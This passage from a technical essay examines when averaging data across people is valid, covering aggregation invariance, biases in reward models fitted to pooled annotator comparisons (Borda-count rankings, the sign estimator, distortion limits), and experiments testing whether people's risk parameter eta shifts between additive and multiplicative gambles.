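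Khaw and colleagues studied only eleven people, and they warn that the biases might not cancel out in another sample. The individual biases are therefore better established than the accuracy of the average.

### When averaging is harmless

Some models have aggregation invariance, which means that if the model holds for every individual, it also holds in the same form for the averaged data. Erdfelder and colleagues give the example of Sternberg's law of memory scanning, under which the time a person needs to find an item in short-term memory rises linearly with the number of items held there. Suppose one person takes 400 milliseconds plus 40 for each item and another takes 500 plus 20 for each item. Their average time is 450 milliseconds plus 30 for each item, so the averaged data follow the same law with the average parameters.

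This works because the prediction is linear in the parameters that vary between people, so averaging the predictions gives the same result as averaging the parameters and then predicting. The discounting formula isn't linear in the rate r, but its logarithm, −rt, is. If an analyst averages the logarithms of the two people's values in the earlier example, the resulting rate is 0.275 at every delay, the mean of 0.05 and 0.5. When people differ only a little, even a curved formula is nearly straight over the range they cover, so the error from averaging is small.

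Erdfelder and colleagues worked out the conditions for multinomial processing tree models, which memory researchers often use to explain each response as the result of a sequence of hidden steps. In a recognition test, for example, a person may recognise an old word with probability D and, failing that, guess that it is old with probability g. The chance of answering "old" is then D + (1 − D)g. If g is 0.5 for two people whose values of D are 0.2 and 0.8, they answer "old" 60% and 90% of the time. The average is 75%, which is also what the formula gives for the average D of 0.5.

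The average rate of "old" responses doesn't match the rate calculated from the average parameters if people who recognise more words also guess "old" more often. If D and g are both 0.2 for one person and both 0.8 for the other, the average rate is 66%, but the formula gives 75% for the average parameters. A mismatch also occurs if a parameter appears more than once in the same sequence of steps. Someone who recalls each of two words with probability u recalls both with probability u². For people with u at 0.2 and 0.8, that averages 34%, compared with 25% for the average u. Aggregation invariance holds however much people differ if no parameter repeats within a sequence and parameters that occur together are independent across people.

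Real data rarely meet these conditions perfectly, so Erdfelder and colleagues simulated nearly 9,000 combinations of settings for a model of how people recall pairs of words. They concluded that the bias in pooled estimates was negligible in practice unless the parameters had standard deviations across people above 0.15. They also cite Singmann and colleagues' analysis of 164 published data sets with 13,956 participants, in which the average parameters from pooled, partially pooled and individual methods typically differed by less than 0.04.

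Significance tests on pooled data were much less reliable. In simulations with 100 people, 20 word pairs and 20 single words per person, and a standard deviation of 0.20, the usual test could reject a true model more than half the time, instead of the intended 5%. The test assumes everyone is identical, so ordinary differences between people count as evidence against the model.

Averaging can also work for response times. Pooling the raw times of a fast person and a slow person can create a distribution with two humps, even if each person's times have only one. Researchers often instead find each person's quantiles, such as the times below which 10%, 50% and 90% of their responses fall, and average each quantile across people. Smith and Little explain that this preserves the shape of the distribution if people's distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch. Each quantile is then a linear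 function of a person's shift and stretch, just as time is a linear function of set size in Sternberg's law. Real distributions have this structure only approximately, but when researchers fit the diffusion model, in which people accumulate noisy evidence until they reach a threshold, the results from averaged quantiles agree fairly well with the average of individual fits.

Aggregation invariance means that if a law holds for everyone, it holds for the average. It doesn't let a researcher infer from the average that the law holds for each person. The ten people who learned through sudden insight each went from failure to success in a single step, yet their average was a perfectly straight line. Since a linear law is aggregation invariant, a curved average would refute the claim that everyone follows one, but a straight average doesn't confirm it. Erdfelder and colleagues state that their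 results assume a model that already holds for each participant, and they recommend testing participants individually if there is reason to doubt this.

Models of choice are usually nonlinear, so a pooled estimate may not even equal the mean of the individual estimates. Choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model follow an S-shaped curve, and isoelastic utility isn't linear in η. This is why the pooled estimate for Ann and Ben fell below the mean of their individual estimates. A reward model fitted to many annotators has the same problem.

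### Many people or many answers

Fitting each person separately can also give very inaccurate estimates when there are few answers per person. Someone who picks A over B with a probability of 0.9 has about a two-thirds chance of picking A four times out of four. If they do, maximum likelihood gives an infinite utility difference. Averaging over more people doesn't remove these errors because, as Erdfelder and colleagues note, estimates from small amounts of data can all be biased in the same direction. In their simulations, pooled data generally gave better estimates of the average parameters than separate fits did.

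Smith and Little report a similar finding by Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin, who simulated models of forgetting, categorisation and the integration of information. When each person completed only a few trials, group data often recovered the true parameters better than individual data. But Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of Drawing Inferences about Cognitive Processes from Model Fits*, obtained reasonably accurate parameter values only from individual fits, and only for some parameters of a complex model. They found that the outcome depended strongly on the complexity of the model and the number of people. Smith and Little conclude that no general rule determines when to aggregate. Partial pooling, also called hierarchical modelling, is a compromise between group and individual fits.

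Sometimes a check at the individual level largely supports the group result. For example, people often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, such as "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers." An analysis by Dube and colleagues suggested that believable conclusions make people readier to accept arguments in general but no worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. This contradicted most theories of reasoning, and critics suspected that aggregation had produced it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using a model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. The result held across the combined data, though there were signs that it depended on a person's reasoning ability.

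Smith and Little advocate testing a few people many times each. Each participant is then a separate replication, so researchers can see directly whether the same pattern recurs. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that vision studies often report just two or three observers. The approach requires a task that people can repeat many times without earlier trials changing their later responses. This condition may be harder to meet with judgements of value than with judgements of brightness.

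Smith and Little compared individual and group analyses by simulating an experiment with two manipulations that affect response time. The effects of the manipulations added up for some simulated people and interacted for others. Each person gave 400 responses in every condition. Individual analyses detected the interaction more than 90% of the time in people who had it. With four people, an analysis of the averages did as well only when all four had the interaction. When one lacked it, the detection rate fell to about 30%. Larger samples raised that rate, but a significant group result still didn't show that some people lacked the interaction.

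A small study can't establish how common a pattern is. Smith and Little suggest that researchers who find an effect in ten out of twelve people can reasonably call it fairly replicable. But if those twelve are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population with the effect runs from about 52% to 98%. Smith and Little accept that questions about populations need larger samples. To support premise 2, a study needs enough choices from each person to test whether that person follows the pattern, and enough people to estimate how many do.

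## What a reward model fitted to pooled choices recovers

A reward model trained on many annotators' comparisons is usually a pooled fit of the Bradley–Terry model, so it depends on premise 2. Developers are more likely to hope that it recovers the population-average utility, the mean of people's utilities for each response, than to claim that it describes each annotator. The pooled estimate for Ann and Ben had the right sign but was smaller than their average. For other mixtures of people, the sign can also be wrong.

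### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose a developer asks people to choose between a chatbot's current style, which has a utility of 0 for everyone, and a new one. The new style has a utility of +1 for 70% of people and −4 for the other 30%. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The average utility of the new style is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so adopting it would make people worse off on average.

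People in the majority choose the new style 73.1% of the time and people in the minority 1.8% of the time. The pooled share is therefore 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018, or about 0.517. Fitting a single utility to this share by maximum likelihood gives log(0.517/0.483), or about +0.07, which favours the new style. If everyone had the average utility of −0.5, the share would be 0.38.

The average of several logistic probabilities differs from the logistic of the average utility because the curve flattens at both ends. A utility of +1 raises a person's probability of choosing the new style 23 percentage points above one half. A utility of −4 lowers it by 48 points, only about twice as far, although the preference is four times as strong. No utility can lower it by more than 50 points, so with a 70% majority at +1, the pooled share stays above 51% however much the minority dislikes the new style.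 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a general version of this example to show that the harm can be arbitrarily large.

Adding respondents makes the wrong answer more likely. If 100 people each answer once, the new style wins a majority about 60% of the time. With 1,000 people, it wins about 85% of the time, and with 10,000, more than 99.9%.

Calling this answer wrong assumes that −4 measures how much the minority dislikes the new style. Since choices depend only on the product of β and utility, the minority could equally have a utility of −1 and a β of 4. The average utility would then be +0.4, and the pooled fit would have the right sign. An analyst therefore needs a way to compare utilities between people before deciding whether a pooled fit has failed.

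### Ranking by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who is answering. They proved that with more than two options, utilities fitted to pooled choices rank the options by Borda count if all pairs are equally likely to be compared. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats one of the others. Borda count is also a well-known voting rule, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

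Suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses the reply they prefer.

| Reply | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

A pooled fit ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to both B and C. A may also have the highest average utility. If that 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. The majority preference on every pair then matches the ranking by average utility, but the pooled fit still ranks B above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist.

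Maximum likelihood produces this ranking because it adjusts the utilities until each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed win rate. Raising an option's utility raises its predicted win rate, so the option with the highest average win rate receives the highest utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat this as a case of developers unintentionally adopting a voting rule.

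Borda count largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, slightly inconveniences most users but matters a great deal to a few. A pooled reward model would learn to omit this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too, so using average utility as the goal needs separate justification.

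They also found that the pooled ranking generally matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for each option. The Pell Grant example violates the second condition because opinions about the grant information vary far more than opinions about most other content.

The Borda ranking also depends on which options people happen to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of user:

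| Reply | Utility to type 1 | Utility to type 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reply Y has the highest average utility. If Z makes up 2% of the replies that the developer samples for comparison, and X and Y split the rest equally, pooled training ranks Y first. If Z's share rises to 4%, pooled training ranks X first, even though everyone's preferences are the same. Unlimited data would not remove this difference. The ranking can also depend on β. When all three replies are equally common in the sample, X ranks first at β = 1, but Y ranks first if everyone's β falls to 0.5.

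The same paper looked for this effect in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers inferred the utility of each of the four answers to three political groups. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The third answer had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A modest change in how answers were sampled produced a different Borda winner. The paper reports similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. These are real opinions, but the respondents never compared pairs of answers, so the example depends on the model used to infer their utilities.

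### Decisive people count for less

Borda count describes how a pooled fit ranks options. Aouad and colleagues derived a result about how much influence each person has. They assume utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as accuracy and chattiness, and that each person has their own weights. They also assume the differences in features between paired responses follow a bell curve.

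Maximum likelihood chooses the pooled coefficients so that predicted choices have the same association with each feature as actual choices. Under the bell-curve assumption, each person's contribution to that association is proportional to their own coefficients multiplied by the average steepness of their logistic curve over the pairs. The steepness at a choice probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The pooled coefficients are therefore proportional to a weighted average of people's coefficients, with less weight on people who choose decisively.

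Suppose half of a population has coefficients of 2 for accuracy and −1 for chattiness, while the other half has coefficients of 0 and 1. The average coefficients are 1 and 0. If the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled fit gives a weight of about 0.14 to the first half, whose choices are more decisive, and about 0.21 to the second. Chattiness therefore gets a positive coefficient, nearly a quarter as large as the one for accuracy. A chatbot trained on this fit would become chattier, even though extra chattiness makes no difference to average utility.

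As a person's coefficients grow, their weight in a pooled fit shrinks towards zero, but their contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the coefficients, levels off at a positive value. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that in the limit a pooled fit ignores the people who care most. The 30% minority could likewise lower the pooled share for the new chatbot style, but only up to a limit.

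### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose an alternative, the sign estimator. Ordinary training fits utilities to choice probabilities, so it matters whether 55% or 95% of people choose a response. The sign estimator instead selects the utilities whose ordering agrees with as many individual choices as possible. With unlimited data, it is meant to give the majority's choice in each pair the higher utility.

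This gives the order of average utilities if preferences are symmetric, meaning that people's utilities are as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. The deviations then balance, so a majority of choices go to the option with the higher average utility. The accuracy example meets this condition. If one response is more accurate by a and chattier by b, the two halves of the population have utility differences of 2a − b and b. Their average choice probability is above one half exactly when a is positive, whatever b is. The sign estimator would therefore give chattiness no weight, whereas the ordinary pooled fit is biased despite the symmetry.

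The symmetry condition holds under the common assumption in economics that people's coefficients follow a bell curve. However, the method recovers the order of the average utilities but not their overall scale. Its guaranteed error also falls roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins". Each twin was a language model prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model estimated the probability that the person would prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a set of coefficients to each twin's probabilities and treated these as the true preferences. They then simulated choices and tried to recover the average coefficients from them.

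The standard pooled estimate pointed 63° away from the true average, where 0° would be a perfect match and 90° would mean no relationship. The sign estimator reduced this error to about 41°, and cut the proportion of pairs on which the estimate and the true average favoured different responses from about 12% to 8%. Exaggerating the differences between twins made both methods less accurate, but the sign estimator kept its advantage, with a disagreement rate of 11% at the highest setting compared with 18% for the standard method.

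The simulation did not enforce the symmetry assumption, so its results suggest the method can tolerate some departure from it. But the twins' preferences came from a language model, and the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real annotators may differ from one another in ways the method handles less well.

Without symmetry, the sign estimator can fail as badly as the standard fit. In the chatbot-style example, 70% of people value the new style 1.5 units above the average and 30% value it 3.5 units below. The new style wins 51.7% of choices, so the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the standard fit does. The analyst can't detect this failure from pooled choices, because a symmetric population in which everyone valued the new style at 0.07 would produce the same share.

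### One comparison per person

This problem affects every method that has only one comparison from each person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility such a method can lose. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so 1 is perfect and 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible. The paper assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

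Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The limit holds even with unlimited respondents.

A version of their proof with β = 5 shows why. About 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all other replies at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. When people compare the special reply with an ordinary one, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, which averages 50%. Everyone is indifferent between ordinary replies, so those pairs also split evenly. The special reply has an average utility of 0.20 and each ordinary reply 0.08, but a method given only these choices can't do better than guess which reply is special.

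The analyst could learn that people disagree about the special reply by collecting more answers from the same people. If each person compared it with two ordinary replies and answered independently, 31% would choose it both times, compared with 25% if everyone were tossing a coin. A minority that hated the reply could also produce the 31%, so the analyst would need a third answer from each person to tell the two populations apart.

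Standard pooled training can't use this information because it doesn't record which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to pooled training when people give several answers. They also found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. At β = 5, this method could still lose about 60% of the achievable average utility in the worst case. These figures are guarantees for the least favourable population and don't estimate the loss in a typical one.

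### One policy for several types of people

Developers often need a single policy (one rule for choosing responses) that serves everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that this policy should maximise average utility across user types. The argument starts from the fact that choices don't identify the zero point of anyone's utilities, so a method of combining utilities is well defined only if adding a constant to one type's utilities leaves the final ranking unchanged.

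Suppose type 1 values two replies, P and Q, at 3 and 1, while type 2 values them at 0 and 1. A rule that protects whichever type is worse off picks Q, because its lowest utility is 1 and P's is 0. Adding 5 to both of type 2's utilities changes none of that type's choices, but the lowest utilities are now 3 for P and 1 for Q, so the rule picks P. P has the higher average utility both times. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums give rankings that such shifts never change, and equal weight per person is the natural choice. The proof assumes that the types' utilities already share a common scale. Whether a system should maximise average utility at all is a separate question.

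The paper also proves that anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal which option has the highest average utility. Starting with any population, one can add people who are indifferent to everything and scale up the original people's utilities to keep the averages the same. As indifferent people make up more and more of the population, the comparisons approach a 50/50 split, while the average utilities don't change. This works for any choice rule in which probabilities change continuously with utilities, so replacing the logistic curve with another smooth curve wouldn't help.

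With just two comparisons from each annotator, a developer can estimate how much people's utility differences vary and correct for that variation. In the chatbot-style example, an analyst who ignores the variation would use the average utility of −0.5 to predict a pooled share of 0.38. Including the variance of 5.25 in the paper's approximation raises the prediction to 0.53, close to the true share of 0.517.

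Developers can recover the best policy exactly if they have feedback from every user type on every pair. However, for methods that skip the reward model, the only training objectives guaranteed to find this policy learn solely from pairs on which all the types agree. These objectives discard a lot of data if people often disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type or person and average them, which takes more compute and storage.

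### What a good pooled fit shows

If a pooled reward model predicts fresh comparisons well, its predictions are evidence of how often people from the same population will choose each response in similar pairs. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which response will win more comparisons. Accurate predictions don't show that the people share one utility function, or that the fitted utilities are the average of their individual utilities.

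*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives the exact condition for pooled choices to fit a Bradley–Terry model. It must be possible to assign each response a positive strength so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. As with one person's choices, three options are enough to test this.

A mixture of people who each satisfy this condition generally violates it, but sometimes by too little to notice. Suppose half of a population has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half is indifferent. The pooled shares are 62% for A over B and for B over C. If the condition held for the pooled shares, 72% would choose A over C, but the actual share is 69%. An analyst would need about 5,300 comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting this discrepancy at the 5% significance level.

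A good fit can also result from how developers build the dataset. The same paper proves that the condition always holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources. A developer could arrange this without any human choices by pairing a good generator's output with a bad one's and always labelling the good generator's output as the winner. The data would then fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted utility of a response would be the logarithm of how many times more often it appears among the winners than among the losers.

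When the data don't satisfy the condition, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. Gölz and colleagues constructed an example in which almost all comparisons involve one popular response, so the model fits the rare comparisons between two others poorly. Developers usually keep a language model close to its starting behaviour during training, and in this example that prevents it from producing the popular response. Of the other two, it produces the one with far lower average utility. The resulting loss can grow exponentially with β.

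Analysts can look for hidden differences by fitting a distribution of utilities to each response instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of their method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, and 77% with the harmlessness data alone. When it learned from both sets with the criterion hidden, the figure fell to 53%.

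An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data for both criteria preferred the harmful response 25% of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. This is evidence of the problem in real human judgements, although the hidden difference was in the raters' instructions rather than their values. The method can't replace information about who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a broad class of estimators can't reliably recover the variation between people from anonymous comparisons, so any estimate of that variation depends on the form the analyst assumes it takes.

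Even a perfect fit can rank the options wrongly. That paper describes three equally common types of reader who choose between short, medium and long summaries:

| Summary | Utility to type 1 | Utility to type 2 | Utility to type 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, and short and long summaries split evenly. A single Bradley–Terry model reproduces all three shares exactly by giving medium summaries a utility of about 0.013 and the others 0. No test of fit on these pooled choices could detect a misfit, yet a system that maximised the model's utilities would always write medium summaries, which have the lowest average utility across individuals.

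## A shared direction of change and a shared parameter value

A parameter mapping that sets η to 0 in additive situations and 1 in multiplicative ones makes the same prediction for every person. Researchers often test such a mapping by checking whether the group's average η moves from about 0 to about 1. If it does, they might infer any of three things:

- Most people's η rises from one condition to the other (a shared direction).
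- The typical person, in the middle of the group, has the predicted η in each condition (a typical value).
- Everyone has the predicted η in each condition (a shared value).

Suppose five people face the earlier coin toss, which turns 1,000 points into 1,500 or 600. The table shows the guaranteed number of points that each person would find exactly as good as the toss. Anyone whose figure is above 1,000 accepts the toss.

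| Person | η in the first condition | Value of the toss | η in the second condition | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1,142 | 0 | 1,050 |
| B | −0.5 | 1,098 | 0.5 | 999 |
| C | 0 | 1,050 | 1 | 949 |
| D | 0.5 | 999 | 1.5 | 901 |
| E | 1 | 949 | 2 | 857 |

The average η is 0 in the first condition and 1 in the second, as the mapping predicts. Everyone's η rises by 1, but only one of the five people, the one in the middle, has the predicted values. The mapping also predicts that everyone will accept the toss in the first condition and decline it in the second, but D and E decline in the first and A accepts in the second.

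The averages alone don't even establish a shared direction. If all five people started at 0 and only one changed, rising to 5, the averages would again be 0 and 1. A researcher needs an estimate for each person in each condition to tell these cases apart.

### Why growth depends on the type of gamble

If someone starts with x₀ and takes additive gambles with outcomes s₁, s₂ and so on, their wealth after T rounds is

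x₀ + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T.

Over many rounds of the same gamble, the average change in wealth per round approaches the expected change from one round. Wealth therefore grows fastest if the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected change, as someone with η = 0 does. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use this result to explain when maximising expected winnings makes sense. They consider additive gambles unrealistic as a general model of wealth, because the sums people can gain or lose usually depend on what they have. Treating gambles as additive can still work as an approximation when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's wealth.

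With multiplicative gambles, wealth after T rounds is x₀ × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

log x₀ + log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log s_T.

The earlier argument now applies to the logarithm of wealth. The average change in log wealth per round approaches the expected logarithm of the factor. Wealth therefore grows fastest if the person maximises expected log wealth, as someone with η = 1 does.

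### The experiment by Meder and colleagues

David Meder and colleagues tested these predictions in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They analysed data from 18 people, after excluding one who fell asleep and another who failed to learn the task. Each participant completed an additive day and a multiplicative day, in random order, and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155).

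In a learning phase of about an hour, participants lay in a brain scanner and watched nine abstract images change their wealth. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor between 0.447 and 2.239. The experimenters did not tell participants that the rules differed between the days.

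Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. Each gamble had two equally likely images, and participants had to remember what each image did. They didn't see the outcomes. At the end of the day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the results to the participant's wealth, which determined their pay.

Some choices distinguish η = 0 from η = 1. For example, one gamble might multiply wealth by 0.447 or 2.239, and another by 0.818 or 1.496. Someone with η = 0 picks the first because its average factor is higher, 1.34 compared with 1.16. Someone with η = 1 picks the second because one win and one loss together raise wealth by 22%, whereas with the first gamble they leave it unchanged.

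Only 25 of the 312 choices separated the two values in this way. Participants made the choice predicted by η = 1 in these cases about 49% of the time on the additive day and 72% on the multiplicative day. The rise fits the theory, but the 49% is higher than the theory predicts, because people with η = 0 should have made that choice clearly less than half the time. Meder and colleagues report moderate evidence against any tendency to do so.

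The additive-day results look better for the theory when the analysis includes all the choices. Meder and colleagues fitted isoelastic utility with partial pooling and found that the most probable η across participants was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. These estimates use more data, but they depend on the assumed utility and choice formulas. On average, η was 1.001 higher on the multiplicative day, almost exactly the predicted difference, with a standard deviation of 0.345 between people.

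All 18 participants' η estimates rose. Meder and colleagues are more cautious about the values themselves, writing that "most (not all)" participants moved from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility. To compare the estimates with the predictions of two theories, they plotted each participant as a point, with additive η on one axis and multiplicative η on the other. The growth theory predicts the point (0, 1). A theory in which each person has one fixed η predicts a point on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. All 18 participants were closer to (0, 1) than to the diagonal.

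This result shows more than a shared direction of change. Of the five people in the table, only C would pass the test. B and D are equally far from both predictions, and A and E are closer to the diagonal. The actual participants were therefore less spread out than those five, at least according to their estimates. But someone could pass the test without being close to the predicted values, for example by moving from −1 to 3.

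### What partial pooling and model comparison allow

Partial pooling makes the count of 18 out of 18 less decisive than it sounds, because it moves each person's estimate towards the group's. Suppose the average rise is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, and one person's own choices give an estimated fall of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.5. A simple version of the method would estimate that person's rise at about 0.85, which is a reasonable best guess but comes mostly from other people's choices.

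The 25 choices that separate η = 0 from η = 1 show more variation. The share of choices matching η = 1 rose by 22.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If these changes followed a bell curve, the share would have stayed the same or fallen for nearly one person in five. With only 25 such choices a day, some of those results would be due to chance, so the data don't establish that anyone's preferences moved the other way.

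Meder and colleagues also compared the growth theory with prospect theory and with isoelastic utility in which each person keeps one η on both days. They estimated a 97.6% probability that the growth model described more participants than either rival. But their growth model fixed only the average η, at 0 and 1, and let individuals vary around those averages. With enough choices per person, it would also beat a fixed η for the five people in the table, because each person's η changes by a full unit. The model's success therefore supports a typical value of η but is only weak evidence that people share that value.

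### How well such gambles distinguish one η from another

Many gambles reveal little about η because people with different η would make the same choice. Price and Connaughton (2023) studied this problem with artificial agents in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain gain and a gamble that adds 10 or 100 points with equal probability. An agent with η = 0 takes the gamble whenever the certain gain is below 55, regardless of its wealth. For an agent with η = 1, the threshold is about 48.3 at a wealth of 100, 54.0 at 1,000 and 54.9 at 10,000.

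The agents choose differently only when the guaranteed gain falls between their two thresholds, so very few offers are informative once the agents are rich. Price and Connaughton call this decision convergence. They found it in additive gambles and in gambles between additive and multiplicative, but not in fully multiplicative ones, where the stakes grow with wealth.

An experimenter can limit the problem by keeping the stakes large relative to wealth. The largest amounts on Meder's additive day were gains and losses of 428 kroner. Someone with η = 0 is indifferent to an even chance of gaining or losing that amount. Someone with η = 1 would pay about 96 kroner to avoid this gamble if they had 1,000 kroner, but only about 18 if they had 5,000.

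Price and Connaughton chose offers on which their agents were likely to disagree and payoffs that kept wealth near zero. They simulated five agents, with η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and repeated each game 100,000 times. After 30 rounds, the agents' wealth distributions overlapped considerably. After 300 rounds they overlapped less, so the growth-maximising agent was easier to pick out. Final wealth depends on luck as well as η, so an analyst who can see each choice should be able to learn more about η. But these agents knew all the probabilities and never made mistakes, which makes them easier to tell apart than people choosing from memory.

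As a more direct check, the researchers in both human experiments simulated choices by players with η from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and recovered the values accurately. Skjold and colleagues simulated 160 choices per session, the number their participants made. Such designs can therefore distinguish an η of 0 from an η of 1 if people choose as the model assumes. The simulations are weaker evidence that the method can tell whether one person's η is 0 or 0.2, because the simulated values were 0.5 apart.

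### Objections and replies

Eighteen people is a small sample, but Meder and colleagues reply that each person made more than 600 choices for high stakes, with possible winnings of up to about $750, and that the effect was consistent across everyone. This is a good defence of the result for the people they tested. If those people were a random sample and all their estimated rises were real, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population whose η rises would run from about 81% to 100%. However, the participants were volunteers from a recruitment website, and the study excluded people with expertise in finance, mathematics and similar fields.

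A second objection is that participants may not have experienced the gambles as repeated. They saw no outcomes while choosing, and their wealth changed only at the end of the day. In a preprint of *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues themselves describe this design as effectively a single-period game. They hid the outcomes so that a lucky or unlucky run wouldn't influence later choices.

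η = 1 isn't the only sensible policy, even though ten multiplicative outcomes compound. Over ten rounds, the gamble with factors of 0.447 and 2.239 multiplies wealth by about 19 on average, compared with 4.3 for the safer one with factors of 0.818 and 1.496, because a few very lucky runs pay enormous sums. The median result is no change for the first and a factor of 2.7 for the second. A participant could reasonably care about either the mean or the median.

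The study also limited each day's payout to between 0 and 2,000 kroner, which removes those enormous sums. Under these limits, someone starting with 1,000 kroner would receive about 1,050 on average from ten rounds of the first gamble and 1,670 from ten rounds of the second. A participant who knew about the upper limit might therefore prefer the second, safer gamble to maximise expected pay. The instructions don't mention an upper limit, so it may not have affected choices. Meder and colleagues discuss the lower limit, which matters more on the additive day because multiplying by positive factors can't make wealth negative. Protection from large losses could make people bolder on that day and so lower their estimated η. Meder and colleagues reply that a theory that leaves out the limits explains the data reasonably well, but this doesn't rule out an effect.

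Another objection is that expected utility theory may be able to explain the shift. Collins, in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, points out that someone with logarithmic utility and someone maximising growth evaluate multiplicative bets identically. Only the change between conditions can distinguish them, and Goldstein, a critic, argued that expected utility theory can produce a change too. Suppose a person has logarithmic utility for their final wealth and plans ahead. With multiplicative gambles, the logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term per gamble, so planning makes no difference. With additive gambles, expecting further rounds can make the person less cautious in the current one. An analyst who considered each choice separately would then infer different values of η from the same utility function.

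In the preprint, Meder and colleagues reply that this effect would be far too small. Goldstein calculated that looking two gambles ahead would lower the apparent η only from 1 to 0.98, and Meder and colleagues estimate a fall of about 5% for four gambles. Participants couldn't plan much further, because they didn't know how many gambles were coming, what those gambles would be or how much wealth they currently had. Each additional gamble also multiplied the number of possible futures by more than 600. This is a strong argument against detailed planning, but a weaker one against a rule of thumb such as "gains and losses will even out", which requires no calculation of possible futures.

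### The replication

Skjold and colleagues designed their experiment partly to answer the critics. The team published the plan in advance as *Are risk preferences optimal?* and committed to testing at least 50 participants and reaching a set level of evidence before stopping. Participants now saw their wealth throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and final pay was proportional to it. The researchers also removed the limits on wealth in the learning phase that had led Meder and colleagues to discard different kinds of sequences on the two days.

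The estimated η rose in all 58 participants. It also rose when the researchers analysed the first or second half of the choices alone, so continued learning doesn't explain the effect. Differences in luck or in the variability of wealth didn't explain it either. The count of 58 again comes from partial pooling, though when each person was fitted separately, the estimated changes also centred well away from zero. The researchers excluded eight people who failed a test of whether they had learned the images, so the result applies to people who understood what they were choosing.

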